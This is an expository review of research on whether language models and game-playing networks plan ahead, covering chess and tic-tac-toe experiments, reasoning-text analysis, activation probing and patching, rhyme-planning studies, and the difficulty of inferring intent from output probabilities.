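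A change of rules can separate the two explanations. Suppose the prompt states that White's pawns become queens on the seventh rank instead of the eighth. The a-pawn now needs one move fewer, and the results change as follows:

| Black's king | Ordinary rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| d6 | all three moves draw | all three moves draw |
| e6 | all three moves draw | only the push wins |
| f6 | only the push wins | all three moves win |

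Under the new rule, the lookahead player gives the push a probability of 57.6% when the king is on e6 and 33.3% when it is on d6 or f6. A player that relies on the ordinary shortcut still prefers the push only when the king is on f6, and the pawn-counting player still favours the capture wherever the king is. A model might adapt the shortcut by imagining a smaller square. It would not be counting through the moves, but its choice would still follow from the consequences under the new rule, which memorised evaluations could not supply.

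This test cannot be run on Ruoss and colleagues' network, because its input describes the position and has no place for a new rule. Chess960 provides a milder test, since it shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but leaves their ordinary moves unchanged. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) puts the network's rating at 2750 in standard chess, a little below Ruoss and colleagues' own figure, and describes its play in Chess960 as closer to amateur level. This drop suggests that much of the network's strength depends on familiar kinds of position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines the same issue with a similar network that learned from Stockfish 17.

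Language models can at least read a new rule, but their poor play under unfamiliar rules is hard to interpret. In Lucca's invented game, players can take several actions per turn and choose when to end it. The two small language models chose to end the turn in 52% and 71% of their decisions, while a random player in the same games did so in 26%. The models ended turns with units still at home and money unspent. Ending turns early could explain many of their losses to random play, whether or not they could have predicted the result of a particular move. An experimenter should therefore check that the model has understood the new rule, for example by asking what happens to a pawn that reaches a7, before looking for the predicted change in its probabilities.

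## What changes when the model reasons in writing before it moves?

The tests described so far measure a move's probability directly after the position. Most of today's models write out their reasoning first, and this reasoning becomes part of the text they continue. Once that text contains "I will play c4", the model only has to repeat the move. The probability of c4 will then be close to 1 whether the model calculated several moves ahead, memorized c4 from opening books or picked it at random.

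Writing down a move before playing it would ruin any comparison between the move's probability and the number of legal moves. Suppose a guesser picks one of n legal moves at random, writes it down and then plays it. Before the guesser writes anything, each move has a probability of 1/n, so the log-log slope of probability against n is −1. Once the choice is written, the chosen move has a probability of about 99% however large n is, so the slope is 0, the same as the memoriser's.

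### Averaging over reasoning texts

To recover the earlier probability, an experimenter has to average over the texts that the model could have written:

P(m | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(m | x, r).

Here x is the prompt, m is a move, r is a complete reasoning text, and the sum runs over all possible texts. Nobody can list them all, so the experimenter samples N texts at temperature 1 and takes the plain average of P(m | x, r) over them.

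Suppose that 60% of a model's texts settle on c4 and 40% on d4, and that each text leaves a probability of 0.99 for its own move and 0.01 for the other:

| | Share of texts | Probability of c4 | Probability of d4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that settle on c4 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Texts that settle on d4 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.598 | 0.402 |

The average probability for c4 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Someone who looked at a single text would report near-certainty, and two people who looked at different texts could report near-certainty about different moves. At temperature zero, the software would write the same text every time, so repeated runs would never reveal the split.

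The experimenter has to average the probabilities themselves, not the logarithms that software usually stores. Averaging the logarithms and converting back would give about 0.16 for c4 and 0.06 for d4, because a few texts that give the move a very low probability pull the result down.

The entropy of the move is 0.674 when the probabilities are averaged across texts, and 0.056 after any one text. The writing therefore removes about 92% of the uncertainty about the move, and the final token resolves the rest.

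It also follows that reading the final probabilities is hardly better than counting moves. With 100 texts, the 95% margin of error for c4 is 9.4 percentage points if the experimenter reads the probabilities and 9.6 if they only count moves, so they lose little precision when studying a commercial model that hides its probabilities.

Averaging makes the comparison with 1/n valid again, but we have to look at the texts to find out what produced the split.

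### One early word can change the move

Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, shows how early in a text a model's reasoning can diverge toward a different move. Modenbach gave two open-weight models the moves of a chess game and, using greedy decoding, had them think step by step and recommend the next move. Modenbach then replaced a single token with the second most probable one, let the model continue greedily, and kept the 4,000 cases in which the recommended move changed.

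In one example, White was about to play move 19. The original text began by proposing to analyse "the position" step by step and recommended the pawn move b5. Replacing "position" with "step" slightly garbled the opening sentence and left the next few lines almost the same, but the text ended by recommending the knight move Nc5. The stated reasons also changed, from a passed pawn to White's initiative.

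Both texts also contain the same mistakes about the board. White's king was still on e1, but the texts put it on d1 and omit the queen that stood there. They list one knight and one bishop twice, once on the piece's current square and once on a square it had already left. Both recommended moves were legal, but any lookahead in these texts started from an incorrect position.

The model had read the same game in both cases, but a word with no chess content changed its choice of move. The choice was therefore not fixed when the model finished reading. It must have formed between then and the token that named the move, which came too late to explain the difference.

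We don't know how often this happens, because Modenbach selected cases in which the move changed. The swap also forced the model to continue from its second-choice token, however unlikely that token was. If "step" had a probability of 1% at that point, texts that began this way would contribute only 1% to the average. Still, Stockfish's evaluations of the original and changed moves typically differed by about 90 centipawns, or nine tenths of a pawn, so the changes were not just between equally good moves.

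An experimenter could look for where the model chooses its move by cutting its written reasoning after each sentence and letting the model finish it many times. If the move c4 appears in 60% of the completions at first and in 95% after a particular sentence, the model largely made its choice in that sentence.

### Do models use the lookahead they write?

Written reasoning about a game often resembles lookahead, with passages about where the opponent will block and what to play next. Chen and colleagues tested whether these passages affect the move. They ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models, using a version of four-in-a-row in which players can place a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. Several companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

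GPT-5 turned each text into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the player considered for itself, the second holds the opponent's replies to each of them, and so on. For example, a text might mention two possible moves and discuss two replies to one and none to the other. To check the method, a person turned 140 texts into trees by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's for 75% of the texts, and most of its other trees were very close.

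The trees were wide and shallow. The 140 hand-made trees contained an average of nearly six candidate moves but only 1.3 opponent replies. Across the models, the average depth of the longest line ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players'.

Chen and colleagues then compared four formulas for predicting the move from the tree. All of them score a position by the same kinds of features, such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three. They differ in which positions they score:

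| Formula | Moves it chooses among | Value of a move |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | those named in the reasoning | scores at the ends of the lines, carried back by minimax |
| Myopic | those named in the reasoning | score directly after the move |
| Discount | those named in the reasoning | a mixture, with weight γ on later positions |
| No tree | all legal moves | score directly after the move |

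The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. When the two disagreed, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model. With a broader set of features, it was still zero for ten models, but it reached 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort. The researchers also simulated players that used the full tree, and the fitting procedure identified them every time.

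The no-tree formula did worst, but this is weak evidence about planning. GPT-5 was instructed to count the move finally played as one of the candidates, and the analysis excluded turns in which that move was missing from the tree. The other formulas therefore had a much shorter list that was certain to contain the answer. With 30 empty squares and six named moves, a random guess from the shorter list would be right 17% of the time, compared with 3% for a guess among all the empty squares.

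The thin trees may also have hurt the full-tree formula. If a text explores the opponent's reply to only one of the six moves, the formula compares the position after that reply with five positions in which the opponent has not yet replied. This can count against the move the model explored most closely, which may well be the one it plays. The formula's adjustable weight on the threats of the player whose turn it is may partly offset this disadvantage.

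### Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning

A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no scoring formula. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the paragraphs in three models' reasoning by the moves they discussed. Chen and colleagues then removed paragraphs, gave each model its edited text and had it move immediately. The table shows how often the move changed, with the range across the three models. For comparison, the last column gives the results of editing the longest discussion of a move the model had not chosen.

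| Edit | Discussion of the chosen move | Discussion of another move |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision only | 0–2.1% | |
| Also remove the whole discussion | 32.0–60.2% | 0–1.2% |
| Restore paragraphs about the player's own first move | 2.5–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Also restore paragraphs about the opponent's reply | 2.1–3.7% | 0–1.7% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move had a large effect, so the text influenced the choice. Restoring the shallowest paragraphs undid nearly all of that effect, and restoring the discussion of the opponent's replies added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper lookahead but do not act on it.

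The labels leave a gap in this argument. A paragraph concluding that a move wins may name only that move, and so count as shallow even if the conclusion came from a long calculation. Restoring that paragraph would give the model the result of the lookahead without the calculation behind it. A stricter test would change the calculation, for example by replacing a strong reply with a harmless one, and then have the model write the rest again.

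The models still played the chosen move in 40% to 68% of turns when the entire discussion of it was removed. In those cases, the board, the opening scan for threats or computation inside the network must have been enough.

### How far the finding of shallow planning reaches

Earlier research that Chen and colleagues build on found that people look four to six moves ahead in this game, that stronger players look further, and that a formula with tree search predicts their moves better than a myopic one. By contrast, the language models that considered more first moves won more often, and depth made no significant difference after accounting for breadth. The comparison is uneven because researchers inferred people's search trees from the moves they played, but took the models' trees from their written reasoning.

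The study covers one small game and mostly models from 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part in the tournament, but their full reasoning was not available, so the finding does not extend to them. It also does not cover lookahead that happens inside the network without being written out.

"Myopic" also has a narrow meaning here, because a player can fit the myopic formula and still respond to what the opponent is about to do, if the threat is visible on the board. The score counts the opponent's unblocked threes, and such a three usually means a loss on the next turn. The models that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more games.

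Ignoring deeper lines may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to discount positions they cannot predict reliably. The chess texts with a misplaced king and a missing queen illustrate why they might.

### What explanations do to move preferences

If written reasoning reflects sound planning, it should make good moves more likely. Parfenova tested this with three styles of explanation that GPT-4.1-mini had written for its moves in chess endgame puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B had already scored every legal move in 50 of the puzzles, and it scored those moves again with an explanation added to the prompt. In one version, Parfenova masked everything that could identify the move, such as squares and the piece names attached to them. In another, the explanation came from a different puzzle.

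| Text added to the position | GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first | Solution ranked first | Solution in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8–10% | 16–18% | 36–42% |
| Masked explanation | 10–14% | 14–18% | 36–42% |
| Full explanation | 40–60% | 12–18% | 36–38% |
| Explanation of another puzzle | 4–8% | 4–14% | 22–30% |

The full explanations greatly improved the ranking of the move they argued for, but not that of the correct move. Masking removed most of this effect, so it came largely from the text revealing the move. The irrelevant explanations made the correct move reach the top three less often, and the drop was statistically significant for two of the three styles.

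This complicates the experiment with deleted paragraphs, because deleting the discussion of a move removes both the analysis and most mentions of the move. Some of the 32% to 60% of choices that changed may have changed because the remaining text mentioned the move less often.

Chess vocabulary is no better a sign of sound reasoning. Parfenova checked explanations for pawn endings for expected terms such as "opposition" and "passed pawn". A model that read the masked text could guess the intended move 55% of the time when the explanation contained such terms, compared with 26% when it didn't. The intended move was correct in 14% of cases with the terms and 11% without them.

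GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations and another model scored the moves, so these results show how the explanations affect a model that reads them, but not whether they matched GPT-4.1-mini's own preferences. An open-weight model could do both, and the experimenter could then compare its move probabilities before and after its own explanation.

Parfenova also moved a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, and the written move changed in 96% of the altered positions, so the model was not ignoring the board. This does not show that the model worked out the consequences, because, unlike the pawn ending with the king on e6 or f6, the alterations were not designed to change the best move in a known way.

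### Instructions that change the player

An experimenter who wants clean probabilities may forbid written reasoning or give the model a list of legal moves. Either step can change how the model chooses a move.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,000 chess positions under several sets of instructions and recorded how often they chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. A random player did so 14.8% of the time. With a list of legal moves and freedom to reason, GPT-4.1 reached 25.9%, compared with 25.0% when it had to answer immediately. Qwen3-235B fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, not far above random play. Qwen's output probabilities for an immediate answer would therefore describe a much weaker player than Qwen when it reasons first. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both conditions, though it may not have chosen the same moves.

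The list of legal moves had mixed effects:

| Model | Legal moves, with list | Legal moves, without | Top-three moves, with list | Top-three moves, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |

Most of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, benefited from the list. Without it, GPT-4.1 made far more illegal moves but also found more of the best moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed the same pattern with fewer errors.

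One possible explanation is that a list of legal moves reduces deliberation. Without a list, a model has to work out what each piece can do and may find threats and captures along the way. With one, it can simply pick an item. Liu and colleagues describe legal moves as "potential constraints". But these figures record only the chosen moves, not how much the models deliberated, and differences of three or four points are about as large as the margin of error for 1,000 positions. A more direct check would be to extract search trees from the reasoning, as in the four-in-a-row study, and see whether they have fewer candidate moves or fewer replies when the prompt includes the list.

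The list is useful for measurement, but if it also makes the model think less, an experiment that relies on it will underestimate planning. Running the same positions with and without the list would show how large this effect is.

### A model trained to write out its search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a model to write out its lookahead. They first trained a network with 2.7 billion parameters on text about chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it writes the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. They then trained it further on search trees written as text, with evaluations from Stockfish.

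The resulting model starts with its ordinary estimates and picks the most promising moves. It writes out the position after each one, evaluates the opponent's replies and carries the values back by minimax before naming its move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how many levels deep to search. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model's search tree had the requested shape 99.6% of the time. The model also played better chess when it was allowed to search more.

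In one position, the model's first estimates favoured a move to d6. After following its three leading moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model thus gave its evaluation of later positions more weight than its evaluation directly after the move. Chen and colleagues looked for this in general-purpose models and did not find it.

The final move's probability is as uninformative here as after any other reasoning, because the values in the tree already determine the choice. The probabilities of the value estimates are more informative. The model divides the chance of winning into 64 ranges, with one token for each, and spreads its probability over them. For a safe rook move in one position, it concentrated its probability on a 40% to 45% chance of winning. For a bishop sacrifice, it put substantial probability on low, even and high chances, as expected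 for a move that either wins or fails. The spread contains useful information, since without any search the model's estimated chess rating was 2923 when Schultz and colleagues ranked moves by the spread's average and 2875 when they used only its peak.

Better play with larger trees suggests that the written search contributes to the move, but the extra text and computation could also explain the improvement. The cleanest test would be to change one value at the deepest level of the tree so that minimax favors a different first move. A model that uses its search should switch to that move. Keeping its original choice would suggest that it didn't use the tree to choose.

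## Can experiments inside the model settle whether it looked ahead?

Players can arrive at the same output probabilities in different ways, so some researchers study the computation that produces them. A language model computes its probabilities in a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. If a model looked ahead, its activations should contain information about later moves, and its choice of the current move should depend on that information.

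A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as the square where the player's next piece will land. The researcher runs the model on thousands of positions, records the activations at one point in the network, and trains a small, simple program to predict that information from them. If the program also does well on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

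An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two positions that differ in some detail and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the move changes, those activations influenced it. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add numbers to them that push the model towards a chosen concept (steering).

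### Why a probe is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to produce it. Similarly, if a chess move allows only one recapture, a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the recapture from any record of the board. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does much worse, the original probe was not computing the answer by itself.

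A probe can find information that the network computed but that has no effect on its output. Nagar and Tan gave their tic-tac-toe models boards that cannot arise in legal play. A probe could tell these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, yet the models still output ordinary moves. This was not a failure, because nobody had trained the models to flag such boards.

Interventions need controls as well. A large enough change to the activations will disrupt any model, so a change in the model's move may be a sign of damage. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with unrelated activations or in other places and check that the effect disappears.

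### A chess network that uses information about a later move

The most detailed case comes from a 2024 study of Leela Chess Zero, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off Leela's search program and examined the neural network alone. The network gives every legal move a probability after a single pass through 15 layers, and it has a Lichess rating above 2600 when it plays this way. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores about a particular square.

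Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They wanted positions that were hard to judge by general features, so they discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that the full network failed to solve, because they would not have known which continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

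In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network chose the knight move because of the checkmate, that choice should depend on information it stores about h4.

To test this, the researchers changed one detail of each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Effects are also unsurprising at the square where the two puzzles differ and at the first move's landing square.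 Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

The researchers also traced how information travels between squares, which is the job of the network's 360 attention heads. One head often linked the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first, as if passing information back from h4 to g6. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such links. When the researchers set only the number for this link to zero, the odds of the correct move fell in over 10% of puzzles by more than a drop from 50% to 18% would represent.

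Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, for example by linking squares a rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the piece that would make the player's second move and blocked its heads from carrying information away from the square where it would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the probability of the correct first move dropped by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do from its future square.

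A probe predicted the landing square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The patching results are stronger evidence of lookahead than any output probability, because changing what the network stored about a later move changed its present move. But they do not show a full search. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines. They also found that the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less than they expected. A player that worked through the line step by step would need that reply, although it may have been obvious in most of these puzzles.

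The choice of puzzles also limits the result. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature, so the network may have specialised mechanisms for sacrifices and rely much more on general features in quiet positions.

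These findings also make it less clear that Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level network is a one-step player. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength and may have learned to look ahead internally.

Two other groups found signs of lookahead in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary of one of these studies, the network's activations encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

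None of these is a language model. Leela receives the exact board as input and has learned only chess, whereas a language model has to reconstruct the board from text, using a network that is also used for many other tasks. Jenner and colleagues say their results do not permit immediate conclusions about language models.

### Language models trained on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan looked for something similar in three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to write some reasoning and a move, with rewards for using the right format, making a legal move and choosing one of the best moves. The strongest model chose a best move 8% of the time before training and about 76% of the time after. It had also forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves before training, but forfeited none of 154 afterward.

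The trained model sometimes wrote out plans. On this board, O is to move:

```
 O | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | O | X
```

The model was playing O in a position it could not win. X held the centre and was threatening to complete the middle row at square 6 and a diagonal at square 7, and O could block only one of them. The model wrote that if O took square 6, X would have to block in the centre, and that O should therefore take square 6 "to force a win". The model played 6, and Nagar and Tan's solver graded the move as optimal because both of O's legal moves lose, so both count as optimal.

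On another board, the model wrote that no squares were empty when four were, and its move left X free to complete the middle column. On a third board, it completed a winning row but attributed the win to a diagonal on which the opponent held a corner. Because the model gave false descriptions of the board with both good and bad moves, Nagar and Tan relied on the activations to judge how it chose.

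They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives each probe's AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

| Property of the board | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Patterns in rows, columns and diagonals | 0.861 | 0.856 |
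| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The strategic situation includes whether the player has a guaranteed win or must block a threat. The model became much better at choosing moves, but this information became no easier to read. Its readability also stayed about the same in the other two models. In the strongest model, training mainly changed how prominent the existing information was, with the stage of the game becoming a much larger source of variation in the middle layers.

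Nagar and Tan then patched activations between the two boards in each of 100 pairs. The boards in a pair differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. Without patching, the model played the other board's best move in 10 cases. When they copied the other board's activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66 cases. With activations from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in only 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing.

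Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of cues in the prompt, not to search. They cite the flat probe scores and two weaknesses in play. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board does not change the problem, but the strongest model chose corresponding moves on such boards only about 57% of the time. Its accuracy also fell by about 40% in relative terms when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. They suggest that the models did not learn to search because training rewarded the final move however the model reached it, which gave search no advantage where simpler cues were enough.

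The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it may seem. The patching experiment copied everything the model had stored about the other board at the moment of answering. It showed where the model stored its decision, but a model that had searched would have stored its decision there too. Jenner and colleagues altered information about a future move in Leela, but nobody did that here. The probes could also have missed lookahead that took place while the model was writing its reasoning, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

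"Prompt cues" also needs a more precise meaning. A player who knows only whose turn it is and how far the game has gone cannot work out which square to take. The model also did about as well on boards it had not seen as on those it had, even when training had excluded all their rotations and reflections, so it had not simply memorised the answers. One-step evaluation would fit these results better. The model would find many good moves without lookahead if it recognised lines with one square left to fill, and the probe for line patterns scored much higher than the one for strategic situations. Nagar and Tan did not test this explanation directly.

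### Does a model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

Researchers have studied planning more often in ordinary text than in games. For example, a model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the second line's last word in advance, or pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhyming lines. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model had active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept. When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too.

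Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of result into two criteria for planning. First, a feature must promote a particular later word. Second, suppressing that feature early must remove the later word and also change the next word and at least one other word before the later one. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it.

By these criteria, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", its reply to the carrot line. On programming tasks, it both planned and improvised. One task was to sort pairs of values by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma in the sorting command, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come a few tokens later and select the second element. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

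Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. A version without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still showed signs of planning, but sometimes it planned towards the wrong word.

Hanna and Ameisen found that planning over very short distances improved with model size. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences that required "a" or "an" before a predictable noun, such as "an accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in most of the cases that needed it. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Strengthening them also helped mid-sized models that had answered wrongly.

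The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme made them produce that rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models prepared the rhyme but did not reliably build the line around it.

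### A readable rhyme that does nothing

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching to study couplets in three families of open-weight models. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. With probes alone, they might have concluded that large models generally plan their rhymes at that point.

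They then patched activations from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer:

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
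| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme stored at the line break. The rhyme could be read there in the other models too, but changing it had almost no effect on the line they wrote. They presumably used the last word of the first line directly when generating the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. They tested only five pairs of poems, so the 67% is imprecise, but the difference from the other models is far too large to be due to chance.

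In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four smaller open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and did not find a plan at the line break either. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word's feature there and let the model write the whole line, the word appeared at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but its effect lasted only one token.

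Jacopin then copied the activations at the line break, in every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation.

### Is the disagreement about size or method?

Maar and colleagues were much more positive. After testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they described implicit planning as universal. They steered the models by calculating the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then adding it to the activations for a new line. In one example, steering Gemma-2-9B towards words such as "light" also changed the words before the rhyme to suit it: "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

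Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line or at the line break, using whichever position and layer worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. Altering the activations at the last word is close to changing the word that the model has to rhyme with. An improvising model would also end its line differently, because it would look back at the altered word when it needed a rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has already chosen a rhyme, but most models failed that test.

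The choice between steering and patching seems to matter less. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering on the largest model from each of the three families, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break.

Researchers also disagree about whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme word, then had each model complete what was left. Every model they tested chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which still supplied a rhyme, so a small contribution from the middle of the second line would have been harder to detect. Both findings could also hold if models plan a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for the last word of a short phrase, such as "night" in "in the night". Similarly, "light" is easy to guess after "Bathed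 in a golden", even if the model chose the word halfway through the line.

Size explains part of the remaining difference. Gemma's line-break effect was absent at 12 billion parameters and clear at 27 billion, and larger Qwen-3 models handled "an" better. Jacopin's negative result came from models much smaller than either. But Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger than Gemma-3-27B and showed almost no effect at the line break, so differences in design or training must also matter. Ma and Rui could not determine which.

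### What these methods can miss

Recording or altering activations requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Only the developer can run these experiments on commercial models whose weights are secret. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the Claude result from end to end.

Even with full access to the model, an experiment may find no plan because the tool missed it. Many of these studies use a second network to break activations into features, and that network may miss the feature that carries the plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool was incomplete or because Claude did not always plan. Nainani and colleagues' method was inconclusive on 36 of 60 programming tasks. In Jacopin's experiments, the size of the effect varied by six orders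 of magnitude depending on which tool supplied the features. Jacopin's final test avoided this problem by copying the activations directly.

A plan can also be spread over several parts of a network. When Ma and Rui altered one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-27B, they saw no measurable effect, but altering the five most relevant heads together redirected the rhyme in about half the lines. Testing only single heads would have missed their role in the rhyme.

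Results also depend on where and when researchers measure. Nagar and Tan read 11 of 28 layers, at a single point in the text, and tested almost entirely for properties they had specified in advance. A model might represent a threat in some other form, or work it out only after it has started writing. If an intervention has no effect, the researcher may have looked in the wrong place, so negative findings about planning are usually less certain than positive ones. When an intervention changes the present move in the predicted way and the controls do not, the model was probably using the targeted information.

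It is also uncertain how far results from small models apply to large ones. The tic-tac-toe models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those in the rhyme studies on open models had at most 70 billion. Hanna and Ameisen found that short-range planning increased with model size within one family, so the absence of planning in a small model is weak evidence that a much larger one doesn't plan. A positive result for rhymes also does not easily extend to games with an opponent.

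The experiment done on Leela has not been done on a language model that plays a game. Researchers could use a smaller model from the same family to discard easy positions, as Jenner and colleagues did, and then build matched pairs of positions that differ only in their later consequences. In the earlier pawn ending, for example, they could look for activations that represent Black's king catching the new queen, alter them, and measure whether the probability of the pawn push changes. If it did, and similar changes to activations for irrelevant squares had no effect, this would be direct evidence that the model chose its move because of a later one.

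## What can output probabilities say about intent?

Even if researchers showed that a language model planned a move, meaning that it chose the move because of a later position, the model's goal could still be unclear. One move may win a pawn, prolong the game and please the user. A claim about intent singles out one of these outcomes as the reason for the move.

Output probabilities can directly establish that a model favoured a move. Whether it chose the move by lookahead and whether it meant to bring about a particular outcome are separate questions. Favouring a move is weak evidence of intent, since a model can favour a losing move without meaning to lose.

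### One losing move

In this tic-tac-toe position, O is to move:

```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 4 | X | O
---+---+---
 X | X | 9
```

Taking square 9 wins at once by completing the right-hand column. Taking square 4 blocks X in the left-hand column, but X then takes 9 and wins. Suppose the prompt mentions that X is a five-year-old who is having a bad day, and the model gives square 4 a probability of 0.9. The model clearly favours the losing move, since a random choice between the two squares would give it 0.5. At least four explanations could account for this preference.

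The model may have mistakenly rated 4 as the move that saves the game because it detected X's threat there but missed its own line at 9. It may have followed the common advice to beginners to block, without evaluating any moves. It may have interpreted the remark about the child as a cue to play a kind opponent who lets a child win. Or it may aim to lose against any opponent.

More precise measurement would not help, because all four explanations predict 0.9.

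### The same choices fit opposite goals

More games would not necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They divided a person into a goal, which scores every action in every situation, and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into behaviour. They proved that for any goal and any behaviour, some decision procedure turns that goal into that behaviour, because a procedure can ignore the goal and always produce the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

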